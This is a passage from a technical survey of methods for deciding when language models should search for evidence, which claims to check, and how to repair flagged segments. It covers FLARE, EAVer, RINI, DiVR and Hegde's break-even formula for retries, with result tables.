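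While a model is writing, FLARE (2023) decides whether to search for evidence. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the model drafts its next sentence, and FLARE searches if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, using the draft to build the query. If the draft said that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1915 and "15" had a probability of 0.05, below the threshold, that token alone would trigger a search. An unusual but harmless word could also trigger one.

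Later methods trigger retrieval using signals from a whole reasoning step. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) compares its method with several such triggers, including the highest token uncertainty in a step and a probe that flags false steps. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) trains a model that searches more often as its uncertainty about the current decision rises.

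*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines three signals at the end of each step: the model's stated doubt (with a weight of 0.40), how poorly the document collection covers the names in the step (0.35), and disagreement between three alternative continuations (0.25). A small trained network uses the result to decide whether to search. To answer one test question, the model had to work out when the Berlin Wall fell, which film won Best Picture for that year, and who directed it. The model recalled the year, 1989, without searching, then searched for the film, which it was less sure of, and again for the director. It ran two searches in total, compared with four for a method that searched after every sentence.

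The table shows results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. All the methods used the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. F1 here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| When the system searches | Searches per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 48.7 |
| Once, before reasoning | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| After every sentence (IRCoT) | 3.4 | 65.4 |
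| At a low-probability token (FLARE) | 2.8 | 62.3 |
| When a model trained to search decides to (Search-R1) | 2.4 | 66.8 |
| At random steps | 1.8 | 62.7 |
| At uncertain steps (Guo and colleagues) | 1.8 | 71.2 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they come from the same system with the same number of searches. Choosing the steps by uncertainty raised the score by 8.5 points. The other systems also differ in how they write queries and add evidence to the prompt, so timing may explain only part of their lower scores.

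A search can also help for reasons unrelated to what it finds. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that letting the model decide when to search raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 82.1% to 83.2%, although retrieval precision was only 27.3%. The paper suggests that the benefit came from the model pausing to reconsider.

EAVer applies the idea to the claims in a finished answer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If every rating in a group is high, the model judges the claims from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a short summary of the results and uses that summary to judge all the claims in the group. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the model's training material by working through 1,447 examples with the correct labels in view.

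Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with the earlier methods on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The FIRE method keeps searching until it can decide each claim.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |
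| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

VeriFastScore did slightly better than VeriScore, so it doesn't seem to have lost accuracy by being faster. The gaps are approximate, because each method extracts its own claims and is scored only on those that match the reference list. The number of searches is an average over this test and a second one.

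More searching didn't improve the verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule from EAVer, searches on this test rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer, and Macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2. Grouping claims and reusing summaries also reduced the number of searches. Even the best methods in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

### Checking the lowest-scoring 30%

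Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims and 28% of them are false, which is about the rate in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. That makes 280 false claims. The scorer has an AUROC of 0.80, and the scores of true and false claims form two bell curves of equal width. Each check takes one search, and the judge rejects 80% of the false claims it checks and 10% of the true ones.

| Claims checked | Searches | False claims rejected | False claims left | True claims wrongly rejected |
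|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 224 | 56 | 72 |
| A random 30% | 300 | 67 | 213 | 22 |
| The lowest-scoring 30% | 300 | 136 | 144 | 13 |

Checking claims by score takes 700 fewer searches than checking every claim, and it catches twice as many false claims as checking at random. But it catches only 61% as many as a full check would. Of the 144 false claims it misses, 110 were never searched, and the judge wrongly accepted the other 34. A scorer with an AUROC of 0.90 would raise the number caught from 136 to about 167.

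Checking the three lowest-scoring of the ten claims in the Curie answer would cover the shared prize (0.20), thorium (0.30) and the date of the physics prize (0.35). This would find two of the four errors with three searches instead of ten. If the search about the shared prize returns the passage about 1911, and the system compares that passage with every claim, it would also find the wrong date for the chemistry prize. It would probably still miss the false claim that Curie died in Paris, which scored 0.85.

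Random checks can easily miss every error in a mostly correct answer. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the probability that b random checks find none of the f false claims among n:

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. For an answer with 40 claims, two of them false, 12 random checks miss both errors 48% of the time, even with a perfect judge. The 12 lowest-scoring claims would miss both only about 7% of the time, given the same scorer as before and independent errors.

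Checking a fixed number of claims also becomes less informative as answers get longer. Bańka and Chudziak tested this on texts built from claims with known labels. A text with two false claims passed five random checks 22% of the time if it had 10 claims and 88% of the time if it had 80.

Xu and colleagues compared the policies in a real system, using a graph-based scorer and GPT-4o's answers to questions about climate projections. The table gives the F1 of the claims after checking.

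| How the system chose claims | 15% checked | 25% checked | 45% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.704 |
| By the model's stated confidence | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.739 |
| By the graph-based score | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.744 |
| By the graph-based score, if the simulator could test the claim | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.773 |

Checking the 25% of claims selected by the graph-based score worked better than checking a random 45%. Selecting claims by stated confidence did worse than random selection at the two smaller budgets. Leaving out claims that the simulator couldn't test helped at every budget. The same should apply to document retrieval, because a search is wasted if no available source covers the claim.

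In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) made a similar comparison for whole questions, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Average F1 was 0.401 without searching, 0.467 when the models always searched, and 0.483 when they searched only if their stated confidence fell below a threshold. Searching on the same number of questions, chosen at random, gave 0.459. But after correction for multiple tests, confidence-based searching differed significantly from always searching in only three of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and one of those favoured always searching.

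The saving also depends on whether the developer counts passages or tokens. Using confidence to decide when to search retrieved 20% fewer passages than always searching but used 28% more tokens, because the model had to give a first answer and a confidence rating every time. A score that takes almost no extra computation, such as one from a probe, would avoid most of that extra work.

### Errors that never trigger a search

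A search triggered by low confidence misses errors that the model is confident about. Sah and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's stated confidence averaged 85%, but only 36% of its answers matched the reference exactly. The best threshold for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 100%, meaning that they searched whenever their stated confidence was below 100%. At that threshold, GPT-5.5 searched for at least 96% of the questions in every dataset, so almost no searches were avoided. Gemini still skipped the search for 81% of the questions in one trivia set.

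Choosing a threshold means accepting some of these errors. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), accuracy among the answers that skipped the search fell steadily on two sets of questions as the threshold allowed more uncertain answers to skip it.

A model can judge the claims it doubts most more accurately than claims it doubts less. On another test set, EAVer's final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims with rare names lead to precise searches, while familiar subjects lead to vague ones. Their example is "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so many pages mention both years, and a judge can easily misread them.

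Checking a random sample of high-scoring claims can catch some confident errors. Comparing every retrieved passage with the whole answer can catch others without another search.

### Wrong, silent and misread sources

Retrieved passages can add doubt as well as remove it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), searching increased the judge model's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the dataset. This happened most often when the passages were only partly relevant or the sources disagreed.

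FactReasoner can give a less reliable source a lower starting probability, which can reverse a verdict. In the earlier example with two passages, starting the contradicting passage at 0.60 instead of 0.99 would raise the claim's probability from 0.32 to 0.64. Someone still has to decide how much to trust each source, and several websites that copied the same mistake would look like independent confirmation.

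A judge can also make mistakes when it has the right passage. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, first using small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate search methods required two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

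The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15 of these and reached a verdict on the other 18, but automatic consistency rules overturned those verdicts. One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions. The judge correctly rejected this claim in its written reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

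With full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy after a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and extra searches didn't recover the loss. A developer whose system gives poor verdicts should therefore first check whether the right passages reached the judge.

A claim may be true even when a search finds no evidence for it. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims by language models with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, left some part of 40% unsettled, and conflicted with one another on the remaining 2.2%. VeriScore labels every claim outside the first group "unsupported", so only about 6% of the claims with that label were contradicted. For example, an extensive search found nothing for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began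 in 1868.

The number of unsupported claims also depends on which source the system searches. Marinescu and colleagues used FactReasoner to check the same answers to history questions against Wikipedia and Google. With Wikipedia, it found support for an average of 10 claims per answer and left 10 undecided. With Google, it found support for 17 and left three undecided. The average factuality score was 45% with Wikipedia and 76% with Google.

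The absence of a claim from a source is stronger evidence against it when the source should cover the subject completely. If an official list of Nobel laureates doesn't include someone, the claim that they won a prize is almost certainly false. But a few search results that don't mention stuffed tigers are only weak evidence about whether people saw them in Japan before 1868.

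## Rewriting only the faulty segment

After flagging part of an answer, a system can try to repair that part and keep the rest. In factual prose, it can delete a false claim or replace the wrong words. In reasoning, later steps may depend on the faulty one, so the system usually keeps the steps before the error and has the model write the rest again. *Localised regeneration* means rewriting only the flagged unit, or that unit and everything after it. Any repair can leave the error in place or make a correct part wrong.

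### Deleting low-scoring claims

Bouchard and colleagues scored claims by agreement across samples and deleted those below a threshold. One extra call to a language model can then turn the remaining claims back into prose. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90.

More than half of the claims this filter deletes are true. Out of 1,000 claims, 720 would be true at the start. The filter would keep 500, about 450 of them true, so it would remove about 230 of the 280 false claims but also about 270 of the 720 true ones.

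Deleting the five lowest-scoring claims from the Curie answer would raise the share of true claims from 60% to 80%. This would remove the false claims about thorium, the shared prize and 1915, but also the true claims about Warsaw and the date of the physics prize. The false claim that Curie died in Paris would stay because it scored 0.85. Deletion also can't supply the correct date of the chemistry prize, 1911.

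Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered answers seem more confident, which could lead readers to trust the remaining errors too much. Their software therefore returns the original answer, every claim's score and a record of which claims it kept, along with the filtered answer. With graph-based scoring, the rebuilt answer can include claims from the other samples, which may replace some of the lost detail. Rebuilding could also introduce new errors, so the final text is worth checking against the list of kept claims.

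### Replacing a span

A system could correct the date of Curie's chemistry prize by replacing only "in 1915" with "in 1911", but the sentence would still wrongly say that she shared the prize with her husband. Two claims can overlap in the same few words, so a system may need to repair them together.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is an early method for correcting finished text with outside evidence. It uses prompted language models and web search to find evidence, then edits unsupported content while preserving as much of the original as possible. Preserving the original matters because a model could make a text easier to support by replacing most of it.

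*RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects research proposals that present an existing idea as new, with strict limits on the edits. For example, a proposal might claim to introduce a program that searches for information only when its confidence is low, although an earlier paper already described one.

Giving a model the earlier paper often doesn't prevent this mistake. In 175 proposals written with the relevant paper in the prompt, the model recognised the paper's relevance in 137 but correctly credited it in only 61. In 71 proposals, it presented some other feature as new, and the same paper already covered 37 of those features, so a rewrite can move the error to a different feature instead of removing it.

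RINI works in four stages:

1. A model finds where the proposal claims the idea as its own and quotes the passage in the earlier paper that already establishes it.
2. It checks whether the paper also covers anything else the proposal presents as new.
3. A second model call suggests up to four replacements, giving the exact words to remove and the words to put in their place.
4. A program checks that the words to remove appear exactly once in the original and that the edits stay within set limits on size and location. If any check fails, the original stays unchanged.

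In the Curie answer, "in 1915" would pass the uniqueness check, but "the Nobel Prize" would fail because it appears twice. These checks control where the text changes but don't test whether the new words are true, so changing the date to 1912, which is also wrong, would pass.

Du and colleagues compared RINI with two simpler methods on 360 proposals. Five people judged the results without knowing which method produced them. The repair rates cover the 240 proposals that the judges said needed correction in all three comparisons.

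| Method | Successful repairs | Outputs with new errors, out of 360 | Technical method preserved, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision without the earlier paper | 11.7% | 16 | 359 |
| Direct revision with the earlier paper | 39.1% | 29 | 344 |
| RINI | 72.2% | 0 | 358 |

RINI and direct revision received the same evidence, so the gap comes from how they used it. But RINI analyses the claims first and also limits the edits, and this comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two steps. Both methods were told which idea was in dispute and that the earlier paper had established it. A system that had to find the false claim and the evidence itself would probably do worse. The judgments were also somewhat inconsistent, because the original versions of 88 proposals received different labels in the RINI and direct-revision comparisons. Leaving these proposals out barely changed RINI's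 advantage.

### Continuing from the last good step

Replacing a few words is rarely enough to fix faulty reasoning. If a system changes 38 to 36 in step 2 of the egg sum, step 3 still subtracts 10 from 38. It is better to keep step 1 and have the model rewrite the steps after it.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can correct them. The researchers collected 2,186 reasoning traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words, and marked the first error in each flawed trace. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding these errors, but it gave the right location, or correctly reported no error, for only 53% of traces. When a model was given the true location and redid its reasoning from that step, accuracy improved on all five tasks, with little effect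 on answers that were already right.

Even a correctly located error may not need a retry. In one of these traces, a step left "hypochlorite" out of a sorted list, but the final answer still put all four words in the right order. Rewriting from that step could repair the reasoning, but it could also make the correct answer wrong.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests whether models can find their own errors and correct them. Eight open models wrote their solutions one step at a time, looked for the first error and continued from the step before it. The new attempts succeeded 2.7 times as often when the kept steps contained no error as when they still included the first mistake. Three Claude models supplied the reference locations of the errors, so this comparison depends partly on their accuracy.

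In these experiments, the system was told which answers were wrong. When the models had to identify the wrong answers themselves, the process corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. Models also became worse at recognising right answers as the process repeated. Passing on the model's explanation of the error nearly doubled the gain for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, but smaller models had difficulty using it.

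A model that restarts late in a solution can repeat the same mistake. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a model keeps the first part of a solution, such as 75%, and rewrites the rest. Correct solutions often reach the same answer again, while wrong ones typically continue with similar faulty reasoning. *Re²* (2026) counts cases where continuing from part of a wrong solution works much worse than starting again, and trains models to start over when an attempt is going badly.

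### Learning where to restart

Restarting from the step just before the error may not work best. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose a paragraph break from which the model is likely to succeed. For each failed solution in the training data, the model continues eight times from each of several breaks. The network learns to favor the breaks that lead to more correct answers, so its training needs no labels for individual steps.

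When a second small network flags a finished solution as probably wrong, the system cuts the solution at the chosen break and adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." The model then writes the rest. Putting the same instruction inside the model's own text worked less well, because the model often carried on as before.

The team compared 32 independent solutions per problem with 16 solutions plus up to 16 corrections. Across four models and six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 37.1% for the independent solutions and 55.3% with corrections. Restarting from the learned break also worked better on average than restarting from a random break or starting over.

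Most of this gain seems to depend on a tight limit on length. Each solution could contain at most 8,192 tokens, and some models often reached that limit before giving an answer. Jeon and colleagues tested longer limits with three of the models. The gain was 14 to 30 percentage points at the original limit and 5 to 18 points at twice the limit. At three times the limit, it disappeared for two of the models and was 7 points for the third. The restarts may therefore have helped largely by getting the models to finish sooner.

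*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses where to restart using *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and doesn't require training a network. On competition mathematics, wrong solutions had an average entropy about 112% higher than right solutions to the same question. Across three model families and five tests, the method beat the strongest alternative by 0.5 to 10 percentage points. Like other scores based on probabilities, entropy might not reveal a confident error.

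Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, discard the whole solution so that the model can't follow its faulty reasoning again. The model then makes one new attempt after seeing examples of similar mistakes, with corrections that a stronger model wrote in advance. In a test that used the true answers to choose which solutions to redo, GPT-3.5 averaged 76.9% across nine tasks, compared with 67.3% for the best of three ordinary attempts. The examples may explain much of this improvement, and a system without the true answers would also redo some correct solutions.

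### Redrawing blocks in diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right and don't change earlier words. *Diffusion language models* start with masked positions and fill them in over many passes. In principle, they can mask a wrong word again and replace it while keeping the text on both sides.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, found that rewriting only the wrong cells rarely fixed a failed 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzle. When they masked exactly those cells in 77 failed puzzles and had the model fill them in again, it fixed only six, because the surrounding text still supported the mistakes. When they masked a single wrong digit, the model gave the same digit an average probability of 0.87. Masking some of the reasoning as well raised the number of fixed puzzles to 13.

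The DiVR method rewrites blocks of 32 tokens. After each block, a verifier scores how likely the solution is to end with the right answer. If the score is below 0.5, the model writes four alternatives, and the system keeps the original block unless one of them scores higher. The system can do this up to three times per problem.

DiVR raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Base, an open model, from 35.3% to 43.4% on five mathematics and programming tests. It used 1.9 to 3.5 times as much computation as writing one solution. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 78.8% with 2.1 times the computation. Writing four full solutions and using the verifier to choose one reached 82.2% but took 4 times the computation.

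For 114 of the 154 grade-school problems that DiVR fixed, the solution changed in the first block. That block often determines how the model interprets the problem, and later blocks build on it. Only the question comes before it, so these repairs were close to starting again. After one block, the verifier already flagged 76% of the solutions that would have ended with a wrong answer and 22% of those that would have ended with a right one. On competition mathematics, the figures were 50% and 14%.

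The quality of the verifier made a large difference. When Oh and colleagues kept the rewriting procedure but had the model judge its own work with a yes or no, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 67.9%, slightly lower than without rewriting.

### When a flag justifies a retry

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gives a formula for when retries do more good than harm. Suppose a system flags N answers and replaces each one with a new attempt. Let π be the precision, meaning the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The *repair rate*, R, is the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry fixes, and the *damage rate*, D, is the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. The number of right answers changes by

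N × [πR − (1 − π)D]

Retries therefore help only if πR > (1 − π)D. Adding πD to both sides gives π(R + D) > D, so the condition is

π > D / (R + D)

If retries fix 40% of wrong answers (R = 0.4) and spoil 10% of right ones (D = 0.1), precision must be above 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%, for them to fix more answers than they spoil. At exactly 20%, 100 flagged answers would include 20 wrong ones and 80 right ones, and retries would fix eight and spoil eight. At 60% precision, they would fix 24 and spoil four. If the two rates were reversed, precision would have to be above 80%.

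This makes retries risky when errors are rare. The toy scorer for the Curie answer would have a precision of only about 10% on claims with a 4.5% error rate. With the same repair and damage rates, rewriting 100 flagged claims would fix about four wrong claims and introduce errors into about nine correct ones.

The formula gives equal weight to spoiling a right answer and failing to fix a wrong one, and it leaves out the computation that retries require. If the harm of spoiling a right answer were three times the benefit of fixing a wrong one, D would have three times the weight, and the required precision in the first example would rise from 20% to 43%.

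The same calculation applies to the models that looked for their own errors. They corrected 10.8% of all wrong answers and made 3.9% of all right ones wrong, so accuracy stays the same when 3.9 / (10.8 + 3.9), or about 27%, of the original answers are wrong. If these rates stayed the same, the process would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more than 73% of the time.

DiVR was well above its break-even point on grade-school mathematics. It fixed 154 of the 413 wrong answers, but the number of right answers rose by only about 133, so it must have spoiled about 21 that would have been right. These counts and the share of solutions flagged after the first block imply a repair rate of at least 37% and a damage rate of at most about 11%. Breaking even therefore required a precision of no more than about 23%, and about 61% of the flags after the first block were on solutions that would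 have ended with a wrong answer. Keeping the original block unless an alternative scored higher probably helped limit the damage.

### A model that rarely fixed its mistakes

Hegde tested retries on 1,319 grade-school math problems with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open 2023 model that solved 27.8% of them on its first attempt. The detector checked whether each equation was true, whether the trace used the numbers in the question, and whether each later value had a source. It also used a classifier trained on the text of other traces.

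In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. She has nine eggs left to sell, so she earns $18. The model wrote:

1. 16 × 3 = 48
2. 48 − 3 = 45
3. 45 − 4 = 41
4. 2 × 41 = 82

Every equation in the trace is true, but the trace wrongly multiplies the 16 eggs by the three that Janet eats. The detector estimated a 58% chance that the trace was wrong, below its threshold of 68%, so it didn't flag the trace. Of all the wrong traces, 67.1% contained no false equation.

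Hegde also tested traces by changing a number in the question. If the price per egg rises from $2 to $5, the calculation in the trace gives $205. But the model answered the changed question with $450, which suggests that the trace didn't describe a method the model used consistently. On the 847 traces where this test was possible, the test rejected 84% of the wrong ones but also 46% of the right ones.

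Hegde used the first detector for the retries. It flagged 540 traces, of which 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. The retries fixed 58 wrong answers and spoiled 50 right ones. The repair rate was therefore 12.3%, the damage rate 74.6% and the break-even precision 85.9%. The net gain of eight answers could easily be due to chance. The best policy used the changed questions to choose between the first and second attempts. It raised accuracy to 29.0%, which was not a significant improvement either.

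With the same number of retries and the same repair rate, a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 answers, or five percentage points. Doubling the repair rate would have gained as much with the existing detector, and the repair rate had far more room to improve than the detector's precision.

This experiment used only one old, weak model, so the rates probably don't apply to current models. The damage rate of 74.6% is close to the model's usual failure rate of 72%, which suggests that each retry was like a fresh attempt. A model that solves most such problems would spoil far fewer right answers. Its repair rate is harder to predict, because the problems it gets wrong are likely to be the hardest for it.

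Correcting every solution seems to do much less damage in Jeon and colleagues' tests of newer models. Average accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points lower than when they corrected just the 64% of solutions that looked most doubtful. A perfect detector would have raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, in this case because the existing detector was already very good, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

The retries in Hegde's experiment also started over instead of continuing from a correct step. Hegde argues that there was usually nothing to keep, because at most 16% of the failed traces had a correct step before their first false equation. But a trace with no false equations can also begin with useful steps before its plan goes wrong, so the share of failed traces with steps worth keeping may be higher than 16%.

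Newer models also write true equations that follow a wrong plan. This problem may account for a larger share of their errors, since these models make fewer arithmetic mistakes. Hegde's detector wasn't designed to flag multiplying 16 by 3 as a mistake, but a critic that compares the trace with the question could.

The formula holds for any model, but developers need to measure the rates for their own system, and small samples can be misleading. Even with 473 flagged wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for Hegde's repair rate is about 9% to 15%. If the damage rate is held fixed, the break-even precision could be anywhere from 83% to 89%, so the detector's 87.6% precision might have been too low.
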